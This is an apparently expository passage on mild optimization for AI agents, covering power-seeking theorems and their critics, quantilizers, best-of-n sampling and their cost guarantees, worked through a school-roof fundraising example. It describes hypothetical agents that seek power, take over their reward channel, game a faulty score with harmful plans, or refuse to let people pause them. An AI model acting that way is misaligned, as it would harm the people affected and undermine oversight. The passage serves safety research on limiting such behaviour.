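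Turner and Tadepalli connect this to power. An agent that stays switched on and has access to money can usually bring about more outcomes than one that does not, so most permutations of its utilities favour survival and access. In the school roof example, a plan that leaves the agent in control of the parents' bank accounts allows many more endings than a bake sale that ends by Sunday evening. Turner and Tadepalli do not take their theorem to prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They are less worried, for instance, when a change in utilities affects only an agent's immediate actions and not the final outcome.

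### Thorstad's and Tarsney's criticisms

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes an earlier theorem about maximizers by Turner and colleagues, which Turner and Tadepalli generalize. He objects, among other things, that the theorem gives equal weight to every permutation of a reward function, although designers choose reward functions on purpose. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would rank something else above helping her, but that is no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral understanding to harm her.

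Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the model represents the world. Turner and colleagues treat being shut down as a single state, so most reward functions favour larger sets of states over it. Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then they can no longer argue from the number of states. If they accept the conclusion instead, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make agents harmless.

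These are good objections to predictions about what a maximizer will want. They are weaker against a warning about uniform draws, because the chance of drawing a given kind of act really does depend on how many such acts there are. If a faulty score rated all four ways of treating the old lady as acceptable, a uniform draw would harm her three times out of four.

Dreamland would also work on such an agent. A designer could add so many harmless entries to the list that the agent would almost never draw a harmful one, much as splitting the ordinary plans reduced the chance of a bizarre plan to 1.1%. But she would have to know which entries were harmless, and then she could just tell the agent to draw from those.

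Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts part of the argument that artificial agents will seek power. He studies an expected utility maximizer with randomly generated goals, and assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as probable as any permutation of it. This is close to a principle of indifference about goals. Given two situations, the agent is more likely to choose the second if it offers every lottery in the first and some extra ones. The agent is almost certain to choose the second if it expands the range of lotteries in every direction.

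Real choices seldom meet these conditions, since most acts open up some possibilities and close off others. Emptying the parents' bank accounts gives the agent money, but it may bring in the police, and the agent will never again be able to ask the parents for a donation. Tarsney proves that no goal useful for most other goals, including power, can rank every pair of options. In many situations, knowing that power is useful therefore doesn't help predict what an agent will do. He thinks it helps more when the agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

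Tarsney's agent maximizes and chooses at random only to break ties, so his results do not directly describe a uniform draw. But they undermine any simple argument that an agent drawing from distinct outcomes must seek power. Anyone making that argument would have to show that most of the acceptable outcomes in the agent's particular situation require power.

### Are harmful successes rare?

The opposing view is that a random success will usually be harmless, because doing serious harm takes precise steps. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that choosing at random among adequate actions can be a useful safety measure in itself, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about *wireheading*, in which an agent takes over its own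 reward channel. Overriding a sensor may require a very deliberate sequence of actions, so policies that do it may be comparatively rare. In the boat race, going in circles scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to give up about 20% of its score could probably draw from a large range of ways to win.

The argument from free details can favour ordinary acts just as well as bizarre ones. Forging payment orders that a bank will accept may require 200 particular bits, while a bake sale requires only 100. In that case, a uniform draw is about 10^30 times as likely to produce a bake sale as forged orders. Which kind of act is more likely depends on the task, the score and the threshold. There are many harmless ways to raise a few thousand pounds, but most ways to raise a billion within a few days probably involve a crime.

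A uniform draw from the acts that succeed is unlikely to cause harm only if harmful acts are rare among those successes. Being rare among all acts is not enough. Bizarre plans for the school roof make up less than 1% of all the plans, but 99% of those that succeed. The examples from Everitt and colleagues concern the share of successes that are harmful, but their claim about wireheading is a conjecture, and reasoning about action spaces in general cannot settle the question.

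Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of the paper by Dima and colleagues, doubts that the unsafe ways of meeting a goal are rare enough for a uniform draw over policies to avoid them. He adds that such a draw may be impossible to compute in a complex environment that requires many steps. He thinks an agent that does not have to maximize should use that freedom to choose a safe way of meeting the goal.

### Selecting by explicit safety criteria

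Dima and colleagues show how an agent could do this. They give their agent an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measures. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, either oranges or apples, for no more than €1 each. At every step, it picks one act from all those available, by any method the designer likes. It also picks a few others that would shift the expected totals in different directions. It then randomizes among these acts so that the expected totals stay within the range, giving the first act as much probability as it can. The agent meets the goal on average however it picks the first act, so the designer can use safety criteria for that choice.

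An aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the school roof example, a rule that accepted only plans scoring between 5 and 9 would exclude every bizarre plan, but only because those plans all happen to score 10. An agent that can empty the parents' accounts could also stop once it had taken 9 points' worth of money.

Dima and colleagues therefore propose criteria that do not depend on the goal. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to decision rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, so it does not cover these criteria, though this does not prove that they are safe.

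Any criterion may leave something out, so Dima and colleagues advise against just taking the act that scores best on it. They suggest giving each act a probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the act's total penalty under the safety criteria and β sets how much the penalty matters. With β = 0, this is a uniform draw.

Suppose the criteria give bizarre plans for the school roof a penalty of 1 and the other acceptable plans a penalty of 0. With β = 5, the chance of a bizarre plan falls from 99% to 40%. With β = 10, it falls to about 0.4%, and the expected hidden cost falls from 990 to about 4.5. But if there were a million times as many bizarre plans, an agent with β = 10 would pick a bizarre plan more than 99.9% of the time, and β would have to rise by about 14 to bring the chance back down to 0.4%. If the criteria gave bizarre plans no penalty, the agent would draw uniformly whatever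 the value of β.

Finding criteria that work is difficult even in toy problems. Heitzig and his collaborators considered an agent that has a week to bring home fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. They first had the agent minimize a simple penalty meant to discourage extreme actions. It harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then did nothing for the rest of the week. With a similar penalty, it did nothing for four days and harvested the maximum on the last two. Both penalties were calculated only one step ahead, so neither included what the agent would have to do later.

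More recent work uses human power as the criterion. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and has an AI agent favour acts that increase it without strictly maximizing it. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), this gives an agent many desirable incentives but also some worrying ones. The agent might manipulate what people believe and would sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

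## Quantilization: sampling from human-like actions, step by step

Taylor's proposal relies on what people would do, whereas a designer who writes safety criteria has to know in advance what makes an act harmful. Someone raising money for a school roof would hardly ever forge payment orders, and an agent can use that fact even if nobody explains why.

Taylor wrote up the idea in 2015 for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top few percent of a base distribution, ranked by score. MIRI describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It uses a score, so it can reach good outcomes by novel means and is potentially more useful than a digital copy of a person. Its strategies should also be safer and more predictable than a maximizer's, because it starts from human-like actions. For example, an AI system with the task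 of curing cancer could lower the cancer rate by spreading another fatal disease, and this might rank highly under a badly specified score. People would almost never do it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

The two ingredients match two kinds of objective that Marklund and colleagues distinguish. A consequentialist objective evaluates outcomes, so a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. A deontological objective evaluates actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. A quantilizer ranks actions by a consequentialist score but uses imitation to limit how probable each action can become.

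The designer does not have to trust every act that people might take. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected the heap.

Quantilizing also specifies how the agent chooses among good-enough acts, which a threshold alone does not. Taylor et al. (2016) point out that a satisficer would be safe if it found easy plans before extreme ones, but it may find an extreme one first. A quantilizer has a definite probability of taking each plan, regardless of the order in which it considers them.

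Another worry about satisficers is that they might hand the job to a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* is less optimistic, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. If people would delegate to a maximizer once in 10,000 tasks, a quantilizer that draws from the top 5% will do so at most once in 500. But if people routinely use powerful optimizing software for the job, the base distribution offers little protection.

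### The definition

Let γ(a) be the probability of act a under the base distribution, and let q be a fraction greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Rank the acts from the highest score to the lowest, and let G(a) be the total base probability of the acts ranked above a. A *q-quantilizer* takes act a with probability

- γ(a)/q, if G(a) + γ(a) ≤ q;
- (q − G(a))/q, if G(a) < q < G(a) + γ(a);
- 0, if G(a) ≥ q.

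Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an equivalent definition and calls q the agent's leniency.

The middle case applies to an act that straddles the cut-off. Suppose there are three acts with base probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from best to worst, and q is 0.2. The agent takes the best act with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Only 0.1 of the second act's 0.3 fits inside the top 20%, so the agent also takes that act with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Dividing the full 0.3 by 0.2 would give 1.5, which is not a probability. The agent never takes the worst act.

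The agent can rank acts with equal scores in any order, or treat them as a block and divide the block's probability among them in proportion to γ. For the school roof with q = 0.2, the bizarre and excellent plans use up 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for the ordinary plans. Their total base probability is 0.35, so each ordinary plan counts for three sevenths of its base probability.

A quantilizer never takes an act more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would. An act wholly above the cut-off has probability γ(a)/q by definition. For an act that straddles the cut-off, q − G(a) is less than γ(a), so its probability is below γ(a)/q. With q = 0.05, no act becomes more than 20 times as likely, and this cap limits the expected hidden cost.

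No distribution that respects the cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer's. The probabilities must sum to 1, and each act a can receive at most γ(a)/q. The expected score is therefore highest when the agent gives the top-scoring act as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next act, and so on until the total reaches 1. A quantilizer assigns probability in this way.

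*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* also derives the quantilizer, starting from an agent that wants a high expected score but is penalized for departing from the base distribution. If the penalty depends on the largest ratio between an act's new probability and its base probability, the best distribution is a quantilizer. If it depends on the average logarithm of that ratio, the best distribution multiplies each base probability by e^(U(a)/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With this second penalty, some acts may become far more likely than they were under the base distribution.

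The cap also limits good acts. In an example from the same source, an AI can solve Sudoku, but not the way a person would, so its imitation of a person usually fills in the grid wrongly. A quantilizer based on that imitation is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless q is very small, although the AI could easily solve it by its own method.

### From imitator to maximizer

With q = 1, every act keeps its base probability. The agent is an *imitator*, and its score does not affect what it does.

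As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer over the acts that have a base probability above zero. In the school roof example, any q of 0.0001 or less makes a bizarre plan certain, just as maximizing does. If people never chose bizarre plans, the agent would choose an excellent plan even at the smallest q.

### The procedure for the school roof

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

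1. Fix the base distribution γ.
2. Score the acts.
3. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up base probability until the total reaches q. The score at that point is the cut-off.
4. Sample an act from γ restricted to the part above the cut-off.

Suppose q is 0.05. The 9,900 bizarre plans come first, with a score of 10, but their combined base probability is only 0.0001. The ten excellent plans come next, with a combined base probability of 0.0499. The two groups add up to exactly 0.05, so the cut-off falls just below the excellent plans.

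Dividing by 0.05 gives a probability of 0.002 for the bizarre plans and 0.998 for the excellent ones. A bizarre plan therefore comes up 0.2% of the time, or once in 500 decisions. The mean score is

0.002 × 10 + 0.998 × 9 = 9.002,

and the expected hidden cost is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2. The expected real value is about 7, compared with −990 for the maximizer. The quantilizer takes each excellent plan about 10% of the time, and any particular bizarre plan about once in five million decisions.

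### How the two rules are related

A uniform draw from the acceptable set is a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. If every act in A has a base probability of 1/|A|, the acceptable set S is exactly the top |S|/|A| of the distribution, because it contains every act that scores at least t. With q = |S|/|A|, each acceptable act has probability

(1/|A|) ÷ (|S|/|A|) = 1/|S|.

For the school roof, this means q = 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01. It also explains why Everitt and colleagues could call their agent "quantilising" even though it draws uniformly.

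The same argument works for any base distribution. Let γ(S) be the probability that the base distribution γ gives to the set S of acceptable acts. An agent that samples from γ restricted to S takes each acceptable act a with probability γ(a)/γ(S), so it is a quantilizer with q = γ(S). In the school roof example, γ(S) = 0.35 + 0.0499 + 0.0001 = 0.4. The agent picks a bizarre plan 0.0001/0.4 = 0.025% of the time, while a uniform draw from the same set picks one 99% of the time.

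| Rule | Ordinary | Excellent | Bizarre | Mean score | Expected hidden cost | Expected real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 35% | 4.99% | 0.01% | 2.55 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| γ restricted to S (q = 0.4) | 87.5% | 12.475% | 0.025% | 6.38 | 0.25 | 6.13 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.05 | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 9.00 | 2 | 7.00 |
| Uniform draw from S | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 9.96 | 990 | −980 |

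(The imitator takes an idle plan the other 60% of the time.)

A designer can therefore specify a quantilizer by a threshold or by a fraction q. With a fixed threshold, q needs checking because it may be tiny. If the designer demands a score of 10, γ(S) is 0.0001 and the agent always takes a bizarre plan, even though its base distribution is human-like. With a fixed q, the cap holds whatever the scores are, but the acts need checking because some may not be good enough. At q = 0.5, for example, the top half of the distribution includes some idle plans, and the agent takes one of them 20% of the time.

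The choice of base also affects whether the agent tends to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers with a uniform base and need not hold for others. In their *Pac-Man* example, suppose the base distribution gives death a probability of 0.98 and each of the two fruits 0.01. With q = 0.5, Pac-Man dies at least 96% of the time, even if death has the lowest utility, because the fruits account for only 0.02 of the 0.5 probability in the top half. This agent, though poorly designed, does not favour the larger set of outcomes.

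### Why extra variants no longer help an act

Suppose each of the 9,900 bizarre plans comes in 1,000 versions that differ only in trivial details. The acceptable set then contains 9.9 million bizarre plans and still only 100 others, so a uniform draw picks a bizarre plan 99.999% of the time instead of 99%.

For a quantilizer with q = 0.05, the chance stays at 0.2%, because the 1,000 versions split the probability that γ gave the original plan. If they have the same score, they also take up the same part of the ranking as the original did. The other acts are unaffected.

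Splitting an act into versions cannot raise its total probability above the limit it had as a single entry, because each version has its own cap and these caps add up to γ(a)/q. This holds even if the versions differ slightly in score and the agent favours the higher-scoring ones.

The same reasoning applies to details that the score does not measure. In the earlier bake sale example, a uniform draw from the successful plans had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten details that parents care about right. If people get each detail right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of their bake sales get all ten right. A quantilizer that picks a bake sale will do equally well, as long as these details do not affect the score.

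This protection fails if the estimate of γ depends on the number of entries. Suppose a program that estimates γ gives every plan a probability of at least one in a billion, to avoid ruling any out. The 9.9 million versions would then have a total base probability of about 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would take a bizarre plan about 20% of the time.

### Rejection sampling

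An agent that can sample from γ and score the samples can quantilize without listing every act. As with a uniform draw, it can keep the first sampled act that reaches the cut-off, a method known as *rejection sampling*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this method for language models in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, where they call it "rewind-and-repeat". They use the model's own distribution over responses as the base and a reward model to score the responses.

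Let w be the probability that a single draw reaches the cut-off. The agent ends up with an acceptable act a if it draws a the first time, or fails once and then draws a, and so on. The total probability is

γ(a) + (1 − w)γ(a) + (1 − w)²γ(a) + … = γ(a)/w,

so the agent is a quantilizer with q = w. It needs 1/w draws on average. For the school roof with a cut-off of 9, that is 20 draws, though about 5% of runs will need more than 60. The agent only scores the plans it rejects and does not carry them out, so it avoids the danger of Everitt and colleagues' exploration phase.

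A designer who has chosen q must first estimate the cut-off. For q = 0.05, she could sample 10,000 plans and use the 500th-highest score.

Carey describes another method, which starts from recordings of people doing a task. The designer ranks the recordings by score, keeps the top fraction q and trains an agent to imitate only those. This introduces two errors, because the recordings are only a sample of what people do and the trained agent only approximates the recordings. The cap of 1/q holds exactly for an ideal quantilizer but may not hold for the trained agent.

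### Best-of-n

In *best-of-n*, the agent always samples exactly n acts from γ and takes the one with the highest score, without needing a cut-off. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's responses at the time of use, but notes that performance can fall when n is large and the reward model is imperfect.

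Best-of-n picks any given act with at most n times its probability under γ. To pick act a, the agent must draw it at least once. Each draw yields a with probability γ(a), so the probability of drawing a at least once in n draws is at most nγ(a). This holds however the agent breaks ties. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

The exact probabilities show how close it comes to the cap. Let F(a) be the probability that a draw from γ scores no higher than a, and let F⁻(a) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two acts have the same score, Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n picks a with probability

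F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than a, and the second is the chance that they all score lower than a. F(a) and F⁻(a) differ by γ(a), so factoring the expression gives γ(a) times a sum of n terms, none greater than 1. This proves the bound again. The terms are close to 1 only for acts near the top of the ranking.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out a simple case in which the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and larger numbers score higher. Best-of-n then has a probability density of n·yⁿ⁻¹ at y. With n = 20, the density is 20 at y = 1 and about 7.5 at y = 0.95, where the top 5% begins. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a density of 20 throughout the top 5% and zero below it.

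One can compare the two methods by their average *quantile*, the share of the base distribution that the chosen act beats. If ties are too rare to matter, one extra draw would beat all n of the agent's draws with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n has an average quantile of n/(n + 1). A quantilizer with q = 1/n draws evenly from the top 1/n of the distribution, so its average quantile is the midpoint of that range, 1 − 1/(2n). For n = 20, the average is 0.952 for best-of-n and 0.975 for the quantilizer. Best-of-n falls almost twice as far short of the top because 20 draws have a 36% chance of containing nothing from the top 5%.

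This also lowers the score in the school roof example. Best-of-20 picks an excellent plan 64% of the time and an ordinary one 36% of the time, so its mean score is about 7.93, compared with 9.00 for the quantilizer. It picks a bizarre plan 0.2% of the time. Its expected hidden cost is about 2, the same as the quantilizer's, because the bizarre plans are at the top of the ranking, where best-of-n is close to its cap.

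Beirami and colleagues nevertheless find that best-of-n offers a better trade-off than rejection sampling. They measure departure from the base distribution by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to base probabilities. It is at most 2.05 for best-of-20 and 3.00 for a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Lowering the quantilizer's divergence to 2.05 would require raising q to about 0.13, which would reduce its average quantile to 0.935, below the 0.952 of best-of-20.

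KL divergence is a reasonable measure when the goal is to preserve a language model's general abilities, as it is for Beirami and colleagues. It is less suitable for limiting hidden harm, because it is an average and can stay small even when a rare act becomes much more likely. Raising one act's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 to the divergence. If that act is the harmful one, the expected hidden harm becomes a thousand times as large.

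An agent that can draw more samples can get most of the quantilizer's advantage without a fixed cut-off. It samples N acts from γ, keeps the m highest-scoring ones and picks one of those at random. On average, act a appears Nγ(a) times in the batch, and the agent picks each copy with probability at most 1/m, so its probability of choosing a is at most N/m times γ(a). Best-of-n is the case where m = 1. For the school roof, an agent that samples 2,000 plans and picks one of the top 100 has the same cap of 20 as best-of-20, but its mean score is about 8.9.

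## What a quantilizer guarantees and under which assumptions

A q-quantilizer never makes an act more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution γ. Let the *base cost*, k, be the expected hidden cost of an act sampled from γ. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most 1/q times as large, or k/q. In MIRI's examples, the expected hidden cost of drawing from the top 10% of the distribution is at most 10 times that of sampling from all of it, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times.

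### Proof of the cost bound

Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes act a. Since P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q and c(a) is never negative,

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = k/q,

where both sums run over all acts.

The proof's only assumption about hidden cost is that it is never negative. The designer does not need to know which acts are harmful or why, but she needs an upper limit on k to calculate a numerical bound.

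In the school roof example, only the bizarre plans have a hidden cost, so k = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. With q = 0.05, the bound is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which equals the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. They match because all the harmful plans are above the cut-off, where every act's probability is at its cap. If only the idle plans were harmful, the quantilizer would do no harm, because it never picks an idle plan. The bound can also be very loose. At q = 0.00001 it is 10,000, although no plan has a hidden cost above 1,000.

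The same proof limits the probability of any kind of act. If c is 1 for acts of that kind and 0 for all others, its expected value is the probability of taking such an act. A disaster with probability one in a million under γ therefore has probability at most one in 10,000 under a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

### The converse and optimality

Any rule that keeps its expected hidden harm within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden harms turn out to be, must obey the quantilizer's cap. Suppose that an act a does one unit of hidden harm and every other act does none. The expected hidden harm is then γ(a) under the base distribution and P(a) under the rule, so P(a) can be at most γ(a)/q. Since a could be any act, the cap applies to all of them, and the rule can never take an act with a base probability of zero.

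No rule that obeys this cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, which gives the top-scoring acts as much probability as the cap allows. Quantilizing is therefore optimal for a designer who wants the highest expected score and needs the cost bound to hold for every possible hidden cost. A uniform draw from the acceptable plans makes each bizarre plan 9,900 times as likely as it is under γ, so it cannot satisfy the bound for any q above 1/9,900.

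A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work. Many training methods, including the usual ones for language models, keep an agent close to some safe behaviour. According to the result, quantilizing is the right way to do this when the designer can specify a safe distribution but knows nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative.

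### Errors set by an adversary

Taylor also derived the quantilizer by treating the score as an estimate that is accurate on average. The agent knows nothing about the score's errors except that their average size under γ is at most k. An adversary sees the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its draw, and chooses the errors to make the agent do as badly as possible.

The adversary has no reason to make an act better than its score, which would use up some of the permitted error and help the agent. She therefore uses only hidden costs. Her best target is the act whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to γ. If the agent takes this act t times as often as γ would, she gives it a hidden cost of k/γ(a) and leaves the other acts alone. The average error under γ is then exactly k, and the agent's expected hidden cost is

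P(a) × k/γ(a) = tk.

The agent can therefore guarantee an expected real value of at least its expected score minus tk. For any given t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected score, so the agent should quantilize no matter which t is best, unless even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing.

The table shows the guarantees for the school roof with k = 0.1.

| Rule | Expected score | Largest increase over γ (t) | Guaranteed real value |
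|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 2.55 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Best-of-20 | 7.93 | 20 | 5.93 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.05 | 9.00 | 20 | 7.00 |
| Always the same excellent plan | 9 | 200 | −11 |
| Uniform draw from S | 9.96 | 9,900 | −980 |

The excellent plans do no hidden harm, so always taking the same one would be worth 9. But the agent does not know that, and the adversary could have given the agent's favourite plan a hidden harm of 20 without breaking the limit. The quantilizer spreads its probability over all ten excellent plans, so the adversary cannot do much damage by making one of them harmful. *Mild optimization* describes this as trying for a range of good outcomes instead of a single one that the adversary could make very bad.

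The uniform draw is also a best response to an adversary, but one who can make any m of the acceptable acts harmful. The quantilizer's adversary can make any number of acts harmful, as long as the average harm, weighted by how often people take each act, is at most k. This makes rare acts especially dangerous, because a huge hidden harm in an act that people almost never take hardly changes the average.

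Other limits on the errors lead to other rules. *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, which credits Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with the result for quantilizers, generalizes it as follows:

- If the agent knows a limit on the average error, it should quantilize.
- If it knows a limit on the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, it should take each act with a probability proportional to γ(a) × (U(a) − b), for every act that scores above some threshold b.
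- If it knows a limit on the largest error, it should maximize over the acts that have a base probability above zero.

With b = 8, for example, the bizarre plans exceed the threshold by 2 and the excellent ones by 1. The root-mean-square rule would then choose a bizarre plan 0.4% of the time, twice as often as the quantilizer. But the rule would not be sensible for the school roof, where the root mean square error is 10, as high as the best score, even though the average error is only 0.1. An agent that knew only the limit on root mean square error could not guarantee a positive value by any rule, and should do nothing.

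### What the bound leaves out

The cost bound limits the average, not the harm from any single decision. The quantilizer for the school roof has an expected hidden cost of 2, though no single plan has that cost. Each decision has a 499 in 500 chance of doing no harm and a 1 in 500 chance of emptying the parents' bank accounts. A school that needs only one roof may care more about the chance of that harm than about the average.

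The bound also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people's own plans did 5 units of hidden harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could do 100 on average. If one fundraiser in ten cheated, the same quantilizer might cheat every time, because dishonest plans could fill the entire top 5%. The cap keeps a kind of act improbable only if its base probability is much smaller than q.

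The guarantee depends on the base cost of the distribution the agent actually samples from, which may differ from that of the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cautious learned imitator has to give some probability to acts a trusted person would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Suppose real fundraisers never forge payment orders, but an imitator gives bizarre plans a probability of 0.0001. The fundraisers' base cost is zero, but the imitator's is 0.1, so a quantilizer that samples from the imitator can have an expected cost of up to 0.1/q. *Embedded Agency* also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error.

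A high score may also bring no real benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of an act's real value and an independent error, and studies an agent that accepts only scores above an ever higher threshold, as a quantilizer does when q shrinks. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are relatively common, and extreme real values are sufficiently rarer, almost every very high score comes from a large error, and the expected real value falls back to that of the base distribution. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and real value has no upper limit, the expected real value grows indefinitely instead.

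Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for language, and the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but think the errors are probably not independent of real value.

Finally, the bound does not cover benefits that the score omits. Suppose each ordinary fundraising plan, such as a bake sale, brings neighbours together, and this is worth 20 points. People take ordinary plans 35% of the time, so they gain an average of 7 points that the score does not measure. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 never takes an ordinary plan, so it loses all 7 points without doing any hidden harm. *Mild optimization* adds that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely under the status quo, a quantilizer would probably fail to achieve them.

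### Carey's three cases

Allowing for hidden benefits can change which rule is safest. Carey lets the score err in both directions. Let e(a) be an act's real value minus its score, so e is negative for a hidden harm and positive for a hidden benefit. Carey assumes that the average of e under γ is at least −k, which means people may do some net harm that the score leaves out, but not much. Under this assumption, the best rule depends on how large individual errors can be.

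**Hidden benefits have a limit, but hidden harm does not.** Quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If no act's hidden benefit exceeds b, the quantilizer's expected real value is at least

expected score − k/q − (1/q − 1)b.

To prove this, treat b − e(a) as a cost. It is never negative, and its average under γ is at most b + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q. Rearranging gives the result. When b = 0, the score's only possible error is to leave out harm, and the result is the ordinary cost bound.

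Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee, because they can offset harm in the average. For the school roof with q = 0.05, hidden benefits of b = 0.1 lower the guaranteed value from 7.0 to 5.1, and b = 1 lowers it to −12.

**If no act does more than H in hidden harm, but hidden benefits have no limit**, the designer should either maximize or imitate. A maximizer's real value is at least the highest score minus H. An imitator's expected real value is at least the average score under γ minus k. No rule can guarantee more than the larger of these two values.

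For the school roof, the maximizer guarantees 10 − H and the imitator 2.45, so maximizing has the better guarantee if H is below 7.55. With H = 5, the maximizer guarantees 5 and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 only about 4. The quantilizer has a lower score than the maximizer but risks as much harm, because all the acts it takes might do the full 5 units of harm while hidden benefits in the ordinary and idle plans keep the average under γ acceptable. If plans could have hidden harms but no hidden benefits, the quantilizer would again guarantee 7.

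If neither hidden harm nor hidden benefit is limited, only imitating γ has any guarantee. Any other rule takes some acts more often than γ would and others less often. An adversary can put hidden harm on the acts it takes more often and hidden benefits on those it takes less often, in proportions that cancel out under γ but leave net harm under the other rule.

Suppose that every excellent plan does 1,000 units of hidden harm and every ordinary plan does 143 units of hidden good. People take ordinary plans seven times as often as excellent ones, so for them the two effects cancel. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 takes an excellent plan 99.8% of the time and never an ordinary one, so it loses 998 units on average. If the harm and the good were both a million times larger, the quantilizer's loss would be too, but the average for an agent that imitates people would not change.

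This is consistent with Taylor's adversarial argument, which also allows errors in both directions, because Taylor limits the average *size* of the errors under γ. A large benefit therefore counts as much toward the limit as a large harm, whereas Carey limits only the net average, in which large errors can cancel out.

These are worst-case results, and a rule without a guarantee may still do well. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers beat maximizers even on tasks where theory did not guarantee them an advantage.

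### Ordinary acts with enormous effects

Taylor worries that even trivial acts may have huge long-run effects, some very good and some very bad, which is a version of the case without limits. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which behave poorly when the ordinary acts in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Suppose a school treasurer is about to post a letter appealing for donations. In one minute out of every 20, posting it would lead, through a long chain of coincidences, to the death of somebody who has left the school money in her will. In another minute out of every 20, posting it would prevent a death. The treasurer has no idea which minutes these are, so the two effects cancel and her choice of minute causes no additional deaths on average.

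An agent that could foresee these chains and was scored only on money raised would rank the fatal minutes highest. With q = 0.05, it would always post the letter in one of them. The cost bound still holds but is useless. If we count only the harm, the base cost is 0.05 deaths per letter, and dividing by 0.05 gives a limit of one death per letter. The quantilizer keeps the harm found in ordinary behaviour but loses the benefit that offset it.

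An agent that could not predict such chains would be no more dangerous here than the treasurer, because its choice of minute would be unrelated to their effects. The worry therefore grows with the agent's ability to predict the distant results of small acts, and is weakest for tasks whose effects are mostly local and brief.

### Why a penalty for unusual acts is not enough

A designer might prefer to keep maximizing and subtract a penalty for acts that people rarely take. For example, the agent could take the act with the highest value of

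U(a) + λ log γ(a),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the school roof, using natural logarithms, the agent takes an excellent plan if λ is above about 0.076. Below that it takes a bizarre plan every time, since the extra point of score outweighs the penalty.

Even with a large λ, this agent lacks the quantilizer's guarantee, because it still picks a single act. If it always takes the same excellent plan, an adversary can make that plan harmful, and the guaranteed value is −11. That value falls further as the list of acts gets finer. With a million versions of each excellent plan, the agent would take one version about 200 million times as often as a person would. Carey notes that when the acts form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so any rule that picks a single act can lead to an unlimited loss. This applies to every method that picks one act by a weighted sum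 of score and imitation.

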